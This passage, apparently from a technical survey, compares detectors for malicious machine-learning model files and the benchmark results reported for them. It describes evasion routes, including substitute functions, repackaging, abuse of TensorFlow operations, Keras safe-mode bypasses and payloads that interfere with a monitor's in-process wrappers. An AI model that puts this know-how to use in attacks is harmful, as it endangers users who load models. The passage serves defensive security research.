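ModelShield next translates each system call into a general label, such as "open a file" or "connect to the network", so that different calls with the same effect count as the same event. It divides the events into a loading stream and an inference stream, because a sequence that is normal in one phase may be suspicious in the other. It then compares each stream with 195 patterns. Ali and Case drew these patterns from reported malicious models and documented attacks, and linked them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

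| Class | Patterns | Example of a visible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of sensitive information | 83 | The process reads a credential file and sends data to another machine |
| System manipulation | 34 | It deletes log files or changes permissions |
| Backdoors and persistence | 21 | It adds a scheduled task |
| Remote control | 16 | It connects a shell to an outside machine |
| Malicious code execution | 15 | It writes a script and runs it |
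| Privilege escalation | 11 | It changes its own user to the administrator |
| Ransomware | 8 | It encrypts one user file after another |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 7 | It starts a mining program and contacts a mining service |

A pattern is an ordered list of steps, some of them optional. For each pattern, ModelShield keeps a marker at the next step to be matched and moves it forward when a matching event arrives. It needs only one pass through the events. With 5,000 events and 195 patterns, this takes at most 975,000 comparisons, which is little work for a computer.

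Ali and Case generally count a sensitive action as an attack only if a harmful consequence follows. Frameworks sometimes read sensitive files for innocent reasons, so a read counts only if the process then does something such as sending data or running code. Ali and Case's published patterns make an exception for inference, when opening and reading a credential file is enough.

Checking only the order of events would still produce false matches. For example, a model might read the system's list of host names to find a server, then open a connection to download its weights. These events are in the right order for theft, but they are harmless. ModelShield therefore also requires related steps to share something, such as a file path or network socket. Restricting each pattern to a single thread would remove some false matches, but would miss attacks that use several threads or processes.

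A file and a network connection share no path or socket, so ModelShield compares the amount of data. It records how many bytes the process read from the file, then checks whether a later network message is a plausible size to contain them.

Suppose a process reads a 2,700-byte private key. If it sends the key unchanged, the message contains 2,700 bytes plus whatever the network protocol adds. Programs often convert data to text before sending it. Base64, a common method, turns every 3 bytes into 4 characters, so the key would take up 3,600 bytes. Hexadecimal uses 2 characters per byte, so the key would take up 5,400. If the process sends 3,900 bytes, the size fits a Base64 copy with 300 bytes of web headers, and the monitor moves to the next step of the pattern. If the process sends only a 180-byte request for a weights file, the message is too small to contain the key, and the monitor stays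 at the current step.

The check is less informative for small files. A 220-byte list of host names would take up 296 bytes in Base64 with padding, or 440 in hexadecimal. That is about the size of an ordinary web request, so a harmless download could match by chance. ModelShield compares only sizes, so a match shows only that the message could contain the file.

Some attacks repeat the same few steps for an unpredictable length of time, so no fixed list of steps can describe them. ModelShield counts the repetitions instead. Opening, reading and writing many different files in turn may indicate ransomware, and a long exchange of messages with one machine may indicate cryptocurrency mining.

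The pattern list grows as people find new attacks. Ali and Case reported 193 patterns in *The Model Is the Malware*, a summary for the DEF CON 34 security conference. In a separate check that led to a later addition, they asked GPT-5.5, a language model, to find anything unusual in the records of apparently harmless models. It found a model that started *touch*, a small program that creates empty files, and a person confirmed the finding before adding a pattern. GPT-5.5 also made mistakes. In one case it labelled a model malicious with high confidence because Python had looked through the same folders twice.

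### DynaHug: learning from popular models

Nambiar and colleagues based DynaHug on the assumption that harmless models for the same task make similar system calls in similar numbers, and that a malicious model will stand out. DynaHug does not use a list of permitted actions or a list of attacks. The idea of grouping models by task came from research on Android apps, where apps with similar descriptions tend to behave alike. The tasks were text generation, text classification and feature extraction (turning text into numbers that other programs can use).

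For each task, the researchers took the 2,000 most-liked PyTorch models on Hugging Face, leaving out any that the site's scanners had flagged. Popularity is an imperfect sign of safety, as existing scanners had flagged two of the top 3,000 text-generation models as malicious, and the researchers removed them. They loaded each model in a container and used strace to count how often each system call occurred. From these counts they made two sets of features, one recording whether each call occurred and the other how many times.

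DynaHug divides each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, so that frequent calls don't dominate. If the standard deviation across harmless models is 400 for the number of *read* calls and 2 for the number of *clone* calls, which start threads and processes, then a payload that adds 40 reads and 10 clones raises the scaled *read* count by only 0.1 but the scaled *clone* count by 5.

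The classifier is a one-class support vector machine (SVM), a method that learns the region where examples of a single kind lie. It suits this problem because harmless models are plentiful and malicious ones are rare. It measures how similar two models x and y are with

k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between their scaled features. The settings in DynaHug's code repository give γ as 0.1. In the example, the squared distance between the altered model and the original is 0.1² + 5² = 25.01, so their similarity is exp(−2.501), or about 0.08. Two identical models have a similarity of 1. With the 40 additional reads alone, the similarity would be 0.999 and the classifier would barely register the change.

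The classifier computes a weighted sum of the new model's similarities to selected training models, and labels the new model malicious if the sum is below a threshold. Another setting, ν, limits the proportion of training models that may fall outside the learned region. The published value of 0.01 allows roughly 1% at most. The classifier learns this region only from harmless models, but the researchers chose settings like these by testing candidates on a mixture of harmless and malicious models.

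These techniques predate their use on model files. *Learning Fast and Slow* (2017), a paper on detecting malware in real time, describes earlier work that applied one-class SVMs to system calls, and a detector for Linux containers that used a "bag" of calls, which records how often each call occurs but not the order. DynaHug also ignores the order, unlike the 1996 method of Forrest and colleagues. Nambiar and colleagues tried adding pairs of consecutive calls, but this produced more false alarms.

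The three features that contributed most when DynaHug judged a model malicious were the numbers of *set_robust_list*, *clone* and *futex* calls. The first helps set up a new thread's locks, the second creates threads and processes, and the third lets threads wait for one another. None of these calls is harmful. Many payloads make them when starting new processes and threads, but so does a harmless library that sets up a few workers.

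A DynaHug alert contains only the classifier's verdict, so an investigator has to read the full strace record to find out what happened. The verdict means only that the model behaved unlike the training models. A harmless model that uses an unfamiliar library can differ from them as much as a malicious one does, which is a likely reason why DynaHug raised many false alarms when Ali and Case tried it on models from other libraries.

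DynaHug runs every model in the same environment so that the background activity stays roughly constant, and does not attribute individual calls. Nambiar and colleagues note that strace records vary with the machine's software and hardware, so a classifier trained in one container would probably need retraining for another. DynaHug also covers only the loading of PyTorch files, and its designers assume that the payload does not try to detect a debugger.

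### Expected actions or known attacks

Security researchers have long divided monitors into those that look for departures from normal behaviour, such as MOAT and DynaHug, and those that look for signs of known attacks, such as ModelShield. The table shows how the published rules of MOAT and ModelShield would apply to some events while a PyTorch model is loading. Its entries are inferred from the designs, not from tests.

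| Event during loading | MOAT | ModelShield |
|---|---|---|
| The process starts a shell | Alert | Alert |
| It reads the password file and does nothing else | Alert | No alert |
| It writes a harmless text file in an unlisted folder | Alert | No alert |
| A new version of the framework reads an unlisted system file | Alert, until an analyst adds the file | No alert |
| It does something harmful that matches no existing pattern | Alert, if the action is off the list | No alert, until someone adds a pattern |

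The model that started *touch* is a real example of the case in the last row. ModelShield classified it as harmless until GPT-5.5 identified it. MOAT has no boundary for scikit-learn, the library that model used, but a list like the one for PyTorch would have flagged the model because that list allows no other program to start.

Allowlists have a poor reputation in general security monitoring because ordinary software varies too much. They appear to work better for models, at least in a test environment where someone can prepare the framework and run one phase at a time. The list of expected actions is also the shorter one to maintain, with 27 entries against 195 patterns. However, it depends much more on the environment where the model runs. On a production server, MOAT's lists would flag much of the routine activity as suspicious unless the operator could separate it from the model's own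 activity.

Attack patterns are less affected by that kind of background activity, and their alerts are more informative. An alert for a stolen credential identifies the file, the destination and the steps between them, while MOAT reports a single forbidden action with its path and arguments. An operator could use the allowlist to choose which events to examine and the attack patterns to identify the urgent ones.

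### Whether a monitor can rely on the framework

MOAT and ModelShield differ on whether any part of a monitor should sit inside the framework. Digregorio and colleagues rejected monitoring there because attackers can misuse a framework's own functions, as in the Keras flaw that let a model file switch off safe mode. According to the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2025-9906 Detail*, settings inside the file could make Keras call its own function for permitting unsafe loading. Python code elsewhere in the same file could then run.

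Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras did not apply safe mode to files in its older format. The developers corrected this in version 3.11.3 by passing the setting on to the code that loads those files. A safeguard inside a framework protects only the code paths that its developers have connected to it, and wrappers have the same limitation. A monitor that gets its evidence from wrappers will record nothing if a payload acts through an unwrapped function.

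ModelShield gets its events from the kernel and uses wrappers to tag them. If a model file misuses a framework function to read a private key, the process still has to ask the kernel to open the file, and ModelShield records the request whether or not a wrapper was involved. If the tag is missing, the fallback steps still assign the event to the model under test. ModelShield also detected published attacks that abuse TensorFlow's own operations, the kind of misuse that worries Digregorio and colleagues.

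Their objection is therefore weak against ModelShield's record of events but stronger against the tags. The fallback steps apply only when a tag is missing, so they would not correct a wrong tag. If the tag gave the wrong phase, ModelShield would compare the event with the wrong stream and might miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

Ali and Case assume that the attacker starts without administrator or kernel access, and such an attacker cannot simply alter the eBPF programs. But the wrappers are ordinary Python functions in the same process as the payload, and Python lets code replace functions while a program runs, which is how ModelShield installs the wrappers. A payload might therefore be able to interfere with them without special access. The published evasion tests covered substitute functions, unusual ways of packaging files and misuse of TensorFlow, but not payloads that attack the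 monitor.

RE-MOAT is not fully independent of the monitored process either. The signals that mark the start and end of each phase come from inside that process, and Digregorio and colleagues do not claim that RE-MOAT can withstand an attacker who is trying to escape monitoring. In both systems, a separate process could control when monitoring starts and ends, so that code in the model's process could not change this.

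The tags matter more on a server where several models share a process than in a sandbox with one model. In the sandbox, losing them would make ModelShield less precise about phases, but every recorded event would still belong to that model. On the server, the tags would be the only link between an event and a particular model, and a false tag could lead investigators to the wrong file. Operators can avoid relying on the tags by running each model in its own process, because the kernel records which process made each call.

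## Tests on labelled collections of model files

Researchers measure a detector's accuracy by running it on files already labelled harmless or malicious. Most published comparisons for model files use the same collection, which Kellas and colleagues assembled to test their restricted loader, PickleBall. The ModelShield and MOAT teams both tested their systems on it. ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 malicious files. RE-MOAT, the working version of MOAT, missed either none or 21, depending on what counts as malicious.

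### How PickleBall builds its lists

PickleBall builds its allowlists from source code, so it does not need to see any models. Each library gets two lists: the functions and classes that a file may import, and the functions among them that it may call. The analysis works as follows:

1. Start a queue with the class of model that the library's loading function returns.
2. Take a class from the queue. If its code names a special function for rebuilding such objects, add that function to both lists and put the classes of its arguments in the queue.
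3. Otherwise, add the class to the import list, and put its subclasses and the classes of its attributes in the queue.
4. Repeat until the queue is empty.

Suppose a library defines a Model class whose only attribute is a Tensor, and the function *read_weights_to_tensor* rebuilds each Tensor from a file name. The analysis adds Model to the import list, moves on to Tensor, finds the function and adds it to both lists. The file name is plain text, which needs no import, so the analysis stops. The loader then blocks any request from a malicious file for the function that runs operating-system commands, because nothing in the Model class leads to that function.

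PickleBall's lists of allowed imports are inexact because Python lets a program attach new attributes to an object after creating it. PickleBall therefore replaces each unlisted import with a dummy object and continues loading, raising an error only if something uses the dummy. Twelve models for the text library flair contained training records of unlisted classes, but loaded correctly because nothing used those records.

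The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library and needs repeating only when the library changes. Before running it, Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of their 16 libraries by hand, changing between about 10 and 100 lines in each. The finished lists permitted 61 to 64 functions to be called, although the harmless models for any one library called only 2 to 11. An attacker might be able to do harm by combining permitted functions, but the researchers knew of no such attack.

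### The test set

For the harmless files, Kellas and colleagues reviewed 400 popular pickle models on Hugging Face and identified 16 libraries that define their own model classes. They collected 252 models for those libraries, each with at least 100 downloads a month. Of the malicious files, 82 came from two earlier studies of Hugging Face, and the researchers wrote the other two to get past existing scanners.

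PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files. It correctly loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones (79.8%), meaning each loaded without an error and gave the same output on a test input as it did with the ordinary loader.

Of the 51 rejected models, 44 were for two versions of YOLO, an image-recognition library. Their files sometimes put the library's name in front of a class name and sometimes leave it out, but PickleBall's lists contained only one form. PickleBall loaded 182 of the 189 non-YOLO models, or 96%. The overall loading rate therefore depends heavily on how many YOLO models the researchers collected.

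Ali and Case found that one of the 84 blocked files contains no payload, as did Digregorio and colleagues, so blocking it was not a real success. PickleBall blocked it because it needs the Transformers library, which none of the lists covered.

### Results for ten tools

For each test in the table, the first number is malicious files missed and the second is harmless files flagged or blocked. In the first column of results, the figures for ModelTracer and PyTorch's weights-only mode come from Kellas and colleagues, and the rest come from Ali and Case. The other two columns come from Digregorio and colleagues.

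| Tool | Type | Original labels: 84 malicious, 252 harmless | Corrected labels: 80 malicious, 254 harmless | Stricter definition of malicious: 59 malicious, 275 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | Runtime monitor | 37 / 0 | – | – |
| RE-MOAT | Runtime monitor | – | 21 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| ModelTracer | Runtime monitor | 40 / 0 | 38 / 1 | 17 / 1 |
| DynaHug | Runtime monitor | 0 / 252 | – | – |
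| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0 / 51 | 0 / 52 | 0 / 73 |
| Weights-only mode | Restricted loader | 0 / 95 | 0 / 96 | 0 / 117 |
| Fickling | Static scanner with an optional loader check | 82 / 252 | 0 / 96 | 0 / 117 |
| ModelScan | Static scanner | 9 / 16 | 7 / 16 | 5 / 35 |
| PickleScan | Static scanner | 5 / 16 | – | – |
| ModelAudit | Static scanner | 2 / 91 | – | – |

For the corrected labels, Digregorio and colleagues left out three malicious files that work only on Windows, because they tested on Linux. They relabelled the file without a payload as harmless and included a 253rd harmless file they found in the published collection. For the last column, they relabelled 21 more files as harmless.

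The first two columns agree closely for PickleBall, weights-only mode, ModelScan and ModelTracer. The relabelled file accounts for the one extra false alarm in three of them. These are the most trustworthy figures in the table because a second team, which had built none of these tools, obtained them.

No single approach had both the fewest misses and the fewest false alarms. The two restricted loaders blocked every malicious file, but they also blocked between a fifth and two-fifths of the harmless ones. ModelScan and PickleScan, which use denylists, raised far fewer false alarms. According to Ali and Case, those false alarms occurred because both denylists include *getattr*, a standard Python function that harmless models often use. ModelAudit missed only two malicious files but flagged 91 harmless ones, partly because it mistook ordinary collections of weights for signs of a known vulnerability.

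A monitor that watches system calls can still miss many malicious files. ModelTracer looks for a few suspicious calls, such as those that start programs or open connections, and ignores the files that a process reads or writes. It missed nearly half of the model files originally labelled malicious.

### Why ModelShield missed 37 files

Ali and Case examined each of the files that ModelShield missed.

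| Cause | Files |
|---|---|
| The payload needed a Python package that the test machine lacked | 5 |
| The payload worked only on Windows | 4 |
| The payload was broken or needed a file that the publisher had not included | 4 |
| The payload only printed a message | 16 |
| The payload only wrote a harmless file | 4 |
| The file did something else without causing harm | 3 |
| The file contained no payload | 1 |

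When the researchers installed the missing packages, ModelShield detected all five files in the first row, raising its total from 47 to 52. These misses matter most in practice, because a user who wants a model will usually install whatever it needs, and the payload will then run. RE-MOAT did not have this problem because Digregorio and colleagues manually installed every library the collection needed. That was feasible for a few hundred files but would be much harder for a whole model hub.

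The four Windows payloads are also a threat, although not to a Linux server. Of the three files in the second-to-last row, one compiled code without running it, another opened Python's debugger and waited for typed input, and the third rebuilt an array from data already in memory.

Ali and Case count all 37 as misses by the system, but say none was a classification error because ModelShield never recorded a malicious pattern and then failed to flag it. That is fair for the 16 files that only printed a message, but more debatable for the four that wrote files with names such as *YOUAREHACKED.txt*. ModelShield recorded the writing, but its rules do not treat writing an ordinary file as an attack.

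RE-MOAT must have flagged those four files, because they were not among the 21 that Digregorio and colleagues relabelled, and RE-MOAT detected every file that the researchers still considered malicious.

### Whether harmless code can be malicious

RE-MOAT's two scores differ only because of the 21 relabelled files. Eighteen of them only print a message or do something similar. One always stops with an error before its payload can run, one compiles malicious code but leaves it for someone else to run, and one tries to run a script that is missing from the collection.

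Digregorio and colleagues define an attack as an attempt to compromise the machine, so printing a message is not an attack. They argue that it also gives the attacker no new ability, because anyone who publishes a pickle file can already make it run Python code. A missing script might have been harmful or harmless, so a file that requests it is not malicious in itself. An operator could add that investigating an alarm about a printed message wastes time.

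Kellas and colleagues define an attack by the attacker's ability to run arbitrary Python code. On that view, the printed message is only an example of what the file could do. Its publisher could run a command that steals passwords in the same way. A model does not need such code, so a cautious user loses little by rejecting the file. A payload that fails on the test machine may still succeed on another.

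The tools differ in the same way. RE-MOAT and ModelTracer, which observe effects, flagged none of the 21 files. PickleBall, Fickling and weights-only mode, which check the functions that a file requests, rejected all of them, and ModelScan flagged 19. Relabelling the files therefore improves the runtime monitors' scores and worsens those of the other tools, although no tool's verdicts change. ModelScan's false-positive rate rises from 6.3% to 12.7%, while RE-MOAT's false-negative rate falls from 26% to zero.

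Someone deciding whether to download a file should care that it runs unnecessary code, so the original labels suit that decision better. The stricter definition is more useful to someone responding to an alarm on a working server, who mainly needs to know whether the code did any damage.

It would be fairer to count the 21 files separately and leave them out of both error rates. RE-MOAT would then have no errors on 59 malicious and 254 harmless files. ModelScan would have 5 misses and 16 false alarms, and PickleBall would have no misses and 52 false alarms. RE-MOAT would still do best, but a scanner's warning about unnecessary code would no longer count as an error.

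### Conflicting results for Fickling

Fickling reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and can also check files as they load. Its best published result comes from Trail of Bits, the security company that develops it, in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025). The company tested it on harmless files from Hugging Face and on malicious files made by adding payloads to some of them. Three other teams tested Fickling on the PickleBall collection. One of them, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), compared it with their own scanner in *SafePickle*.

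| Test | Malicious files caught | Harmless files passed |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits, own files | 100% | 99% |
| Digregorio and colleagues, version 0.1.7, corrected labels | 100% | 62% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, a development version | 88% | 57% |
| Ali and Case, version 0.1.11, original labels | 2% | 0% |

The last result is worse than guessing, because Fickling got almost every verdict wrong. It probably never analysed most of the files. Ali and Case report that it could not read PyTorch's archives and crashed on some pickle instructions. They do not explain how they scored a crash, but their figures would make sense if they counted each failure on a harmless file as a false alarm and each failure on a malicious file as a miss.

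A scanner has to open a PyTorch file's ZIP archive to reach the pickle inside. Fickling has separate components for this. Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) announced one for PyTorch files and another for identifying which of PyTorch's several file formats a file uses. A tester who gives an archive directly to Fickling's basic pickle reader may therefore get an error instead of a verdict.

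Fickling can also attach itself to Python's pickle loader. PyTorch then opens the archive as usual, and Fickling checks the pickle inside as the loader reads it. Digregorio and colleagues describe this method, and their results are consistent with it, since Fickling had no apparent trouble with archives. Fickling's documentation on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, describes two such checks. One uses an allowlist for machine-learning files, which users can extend, and the other looks for malicious content in pickle files generally.

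The newer release did much worse, so the version numbers alone do not explain the results. The method of use and the treatment of archives probably account for most of the gap between the second and last rows. The gap between the first two rows more likely comes from the choice of files. Fickling's allowlist may cover the files its developers selected better than it covers models from specialised libraries such as flair and YOLO. Weights-only mode also rejects these libraries' models.

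ModelScan's results also conflict. Kellas and colleagues found that it passed 94% of harmless files, and Digregorio and colleagues found the same. In tests by Ohayon and colleagues, it flagged every file, harmless or not. They do not explain why, but they counted any issue ModelScan reported as a malicious verdict. The scores researchers report for a rival's tool deserve caution when they differ this much from an independent team's.

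### DynaHug and SafePickle

SafePickle, like DynaHug, learns from examples, but it examines the file without running it. The developers of both report results as F1, a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of malicious files caught, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives. A perfect detector scores 100%. On the PickleBall collection, a detector that flagged every file would score 168 / (168 + 252), or 40%.

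Nambiar and colleagues tested DynaHug on more than 25,000 models from several sources and reported F1 scores of up to 99.63%. They compared it with six other detectors, including ModelTracer and the language model GPT-5.2, and found that DynaHug improved on their F1 scores by up to 44%.

When Ali and Case ran DynaHug on the PickleBall collection, it flagged all 336 files and so scored 40%. They used the classifier trained on text-generation models, but much of the collection is for other tasks, such as recognising speech or finding objects in images. Each DynaHug classifier is meant to cover one task, so this was not its intended use. The result does show that what a classifier learns about normal behaviour on one task does not transfer well to others.

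In a second test, on a different group of files, Ali and Case found that DynaHug gave every model the same score, including a harmless PyTorch model. DynaHug's formula can produce this result. With the published settings, a difference of 10 standard deviations in just one feature reduces the similarity between two models to exp(−10), or about 0.00005. If every new model is that far from the training data, all the similarities are close to zero and the scores are nearly identical. A change of machine or software could create such a difference by altering the number of routine system calls.

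SafePickle classifies a pickle file by the proportion of each type of instruction in it. If a file has 1,000 instructions and 20 of them call a function, the feature for that instruction is 0.02. The features do not include the names of the functions. Ohayon and colleagues trained several classifiers on these proportions, using 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face that they had labelled by hand. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

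SafePickle reports an F1 of 90.01% for its random forest on its own files, against 62.75% for the best existing scanner. The 90.01% is the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting malicious files and one for recognising harmless ones, while the scanners' scores cover malicious files only. The reported detection rates fit a test set of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, with the random forest catching 14 of the malicious files and wrongly flagging 4 of the harmless ones. That gives an F1 of 82% for malicious files alone, which is still higher than the best scanner's score. With only 16 malicious files, one more miss would lower the random forest's score by about four percentage points.

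The more useful test was on the PickleBall collection, with the classifier trained only on the researchers' own files. The random forest caught 93.0% of malicious files but passed only 60.8% of harmless ones. Ohayon and colleagues counted 82 malicious and 255 harmless files in the collection, so these rates give SafePickle an F1 of about 59%, well below PickleBall's 76.09%. The F1 they report for SafePickle, 81.22%, is higher than PickleBall's but inconsistent with the detection rates. PickleScan, a simple denylist scanner, had an F1 of 86.79% in the same comparison.

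SafePickle's clear advantage is speed. Its random forest takes less than a thousandth of a second per file and needs no analysis of the library that made the file. That could make it useful for choosing which files to examine more closely, but it wrongly flags two in five harmless files from an unfamiliar collection, so it cannot be relied on for the final decision.

### Limits of the test set

Earlier detection studies had already found most of the malicious files in the PickleBall collection. Malware that those studies missed could not enter the collection, so the results probably overstate how well similar tools would find such malware. Digregorio and colleagues also note that the files have been available for some time and use well-known methods, which scanner developers have since added to their rules.

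Many of the payloads look like demonstrations by researchers or hobbyists. At least 20 only print a message or write a harmless file, and Kellas and colleagues wrote two others. Criminals who want to steal data have more reason to hide their activity, for example by waiting for a particular condition. The collection therefore gives little information about how often a monitor would catch such attacks.

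All the files use pickle, so the scores don't measure detection of attacks through Keras or TensorFlow formats, the chat template in a GGUF file, or Python code shipped beside safe weights. A pickle-only test also can't show whether runtime monitors work with other formats.

Many of the harmless files are also similar to each other. Half of them come from two of the 16 libraries, a text-comparison library called sentence_transformers and the newer version of YOLO. Ohayon and colleagues found that the collection's files were more alike in structure than the files in their own collection. A tool that handles one file from a library correctly will often handle the rest correctly too, so 252 files provide less evidence than 252 unrelated ones would.

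Even if the files were unrelated, zero false alarms in 252 tests would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a hub scanning 10,000 harmless models would get about 120 false alarms.

Malicious files also make up a quarter of the collection, a far larger share than on a public hub. On the collection, 82% of ModelScan's alarms were correct. If only 10 files in 10,000 were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, ModelScan would catch about 9 of them and raise more than 600 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 70 would be correct.

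## Tests on attacks that file scanners miss

Ali and Case assembled 29 attacks less familiar than those in the PickleBall collection to test their monitor, and Digregorio and colleagues assembled 31 to test theirs. ModelShield and RE-MOAT each detected every attack in their own test.

The attacks fall into four classes:

- The file calls a function that has the same effect as a denylisted one but is missing from the list.
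- The publisher packs the payload in a way that the framework can open and the scanner can't, or malforms the file so that the scanner stops with an error.
- The model contains only the framework's standard operations, arranged to do harm.
- The file exploits a flaw in a loader that its developers describe as safe.

### Substitute functions and unusual packaging

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports a systematic search for the first two classes. The researchers found 22 routes in five machine-learning libraries by which a loading function opens a pickle, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could use in place of a denylisted one. The best of the four scanners they tested missed 89% of these functions. The researchers reported the gaps to the scanners' developers, so later versions may do better.

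Ali and Case based 25 of their samples on this work, 15 with different functions and 10 with different packaging. The other four were published attacks that misuse TensorFlow. The table shows how many each tool detected.

| Tool | Functions (15) | Packaging (10) | TensorFlow misuse (4) | Total (29) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 7 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| PickleScan | 11 | 3 | 0 | 14 |
| Fickling | 15 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
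| ModelAudit | 14 | 5 | 0 | 19 |
| ModelShield | 15 | 10 | 4 | 29 |

Some of the zeros depend on a scoring decision. ModelScan flagged two of the TensorFlow attacks and ModelAudit flagged all four, but both tools report the same findings for harmless models that contain the same operations, so Ali and Case did not count these flags as detections. That is reasonable, but they did not apply the same standard to the function samples. They credited Fickling with detecting all 15, although it had flagged every harmless file in their test on the PickleBall collection. The one function sample that ModelAudit missed made it hang, and a cautious operator could treat a scan that never finishes as a warning.

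The samples were also easier for scanners to catch than the results of Liu and colleagues might suggest. All four scanners caught eight of the 25 pickle samples, some of which used ordinary denylisted functions and so served as a baseline. Running all four scanners would have caught 20 of the samples, though with many false alarms. The five that got past all four each used the same library's built-in compression.

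ModelShield does not need to recognise the function or unpack the file, because the framework unpacks it and the payload still makes the same requests to the kernel.

However, the choice of payload favoured ModelShield. Ali and Case gave all 25 pickle samples a payload that accesses a private key, a secret file used to log in to other machines, because this produces visible behaviour. The samples therefore test 25 ways of delivering the same effect, which ModelShield has patterns to detect. If the payload had only written an ordinary file, ModelShield would probably have missed all 25, as it missed the files in the PickleBall collection that did this.

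### Harm through TensorFlow's own operations

The four TensorFlow attacks come from TensorAbuse, a technique that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025. An attacker takes a working SavedModel and adds standard TensorFlow operations that read files, write files or use the network. TensorFlow runs these operations during inference.

Digregorio and colleagues, who used the same four attacks to test RE-MOAT, describe what each one does:

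- It reads a sensitive file, such as a private key, and sends it to the attacker's server.
- It contacts the attacker's server, which reveals the victim's internet address.
- It adds the attacker's key to the list of keys that may log in to the machine.
- It writes a Python file that takes the place of a popular library, so that another program will run it later.

A scanner can't reject every model that contains these operations, because harmless models use some of them too. Zhu and colleagues proposed also examining the operations' settings, such as file paths and network addresses. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* points out that operations with obvious names for reading files or using the network are easy to notice, so a careful attacker would look for less obvious ones that can do the same things. The study used a system of AI agents to search TensorFlow for less obvious operations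 that remain in a model after it is saved. A scanner that lists only the obvious operations would miss these. The less obvious operations would still need the kernel to open a file or connection, but neither monitor's published test includes them.

According to its records, ModelShield recognised the file theft because the process opened a private key, read it, connected to another machine and sent data. Ali and Case report that it matched the attack that only reveals the victim's address to theft of hardware information, because the process read the system's description of the processor and later sent data to the server.

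That match was probably a coincidence. TensorFlow reads the processor description in normal use, and RE-MOAT's list for TensorFlow inference permits that read. ModelShield seems to have combined the routine read with the attack's network connection. It also reported the connection separately, so it still detected the attack, but an investigator who relied on the first alert would look for a theft that had not happened. A harmless model that contacted a server during inference might get the same label.

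### How Keras's safe mode failed

In March 2025, GitHub's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading* (2025) described a flaw, listed in a public catalogue as CVE-2025-1550, that let attackers run code through .keras files even with Keras's safe mode on. The .keras format describes a model as text. An attacker could edit that text to name any Python module and function, together with its arguments, and Keras would run the function while loading the model. Attackers could therefore call functions already installed on the victim's machine, as they can with pickle. The text format and safe mode together had appeared to avoid this weakness, which is pickle's main one.

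The Keras developers fixed the flaw in version 3.9, but the fix was incomplete. According to OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, an attacker could still supply harmful arguments to modules built into Keras. This allowed a model file to overwrite other files on the machine, which can often let the attacker run code. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) adds that Keras ignored safe mode without warning for files in its older format, so users who had asked for it had no reason to think it was off.

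After the March disclosure, Hugging Face added detection rules from the security company Protect AI that referred to the flaw by number. Digregorio and colleagues report that other static scanners on the site still did not flag examples of it weeks later. A rule for one flaw also does little to detect others. In an earlier study of model loaders, Digregorio and colleagues examined the software by hand and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run code.

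### RE-MOAT's test on framework flaws

Digregorio and colleagues tested whether RE-MOAT would have detected attacks like these before anyone had written a rule for them. They searched the CVE catalogue for flaws in Keras and PyTorch and chose eight that a model file could exploit. Then they installed framework versions that still had the flaws, or turned off the protections that developers had added since.

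Researchers who report a flaw usually publish a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw can be exploited. Most of these only started a shell or wrote a test file. Digregorio and colleagues extended them to carry out the four TensorAbuse attacks, or as much of them as each flaw allowed, producing 23 proofs of concept from the eight flaws. They added the four original TensorAbuse attacks and four that used another Keras weakness they found while developing the monitor.

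| Route | When the harm occurs | Proofs of concept |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow operations (TensorAbuse) | Inference | 4 |
| Five Keras flaws that allowed all four attacks | Loading | 20 |
| Two Keras flaws that allowed part of one attack | Loading | 2 |
| One PyTorch flaw that allowed part of one attack | Inference | 1 |
| TFSMLayer, a component of Keras | Inference | 4 |

RE-MOAT detected all 31 attacks. Its lists of expected actions had no rules for particular flaws, and the researchers did not change the lists after building the attacks. The result follows almost directly from how strict the lists are. Each attack uses the network, changes a file that the framework has no reason to change, or reads a sensitive file outside the permitted folders, and the lists allow none of these actions.

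The test only approximates a surprise attack, because the researchers knew this kind of flaw well from their earlier study. That knowledge could have made them stricter when they checked the lists by hand. However, stricter checking usually causes false alarms, and RE-MOAT raised none on the harmless files in the PickleBall collection.

The PyTorch flaw in the table, CVE-2025-32434, is a failure of the weights-only mode. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* describes it as letting a file run any Python code while it loads. Digregorio and colleagues reproduced the flaw and found that the harm came during inference, but they could build only a reduced version of one attack. Their finding is better evidence for what a monitor has to watch, and it means that a monitor that stopped after loading would have missed this failure.

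### The TFSMLayer discovery

RE-MOAT also helped its designers find a weakness they were not looking for. They were studying harmless models that used TFSMLayer, a Keras layer that brings a separate TensorFlow SavedModel into a Keras model. RE-MOAT's reports include the paths of the files a process opens, and from these the researchers noticed that Keras was loading the second model as part of the first.

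A SavedModel can contain harmful operations, as TensorAbuse showed, so an attacker can use the layer to bypass safe mode. The researchers reported this privately to the Keras team, who confirmed the problem and said they already knew of it. No public account of it existed when the researchers ran their test, so scanner developers could not have based a rule on one.

The monitor recorded an action in enough detail for an experienced person to ask why the framework was doing it. A classifier like DynaHug, which gives only a verdict, would not have prompted that question. The monitor did not identify the weakness itself, since the models were harmless, so this is a different kind of evidence from the detection counts.

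### Flaws in Hugging Face's libraries in 2026

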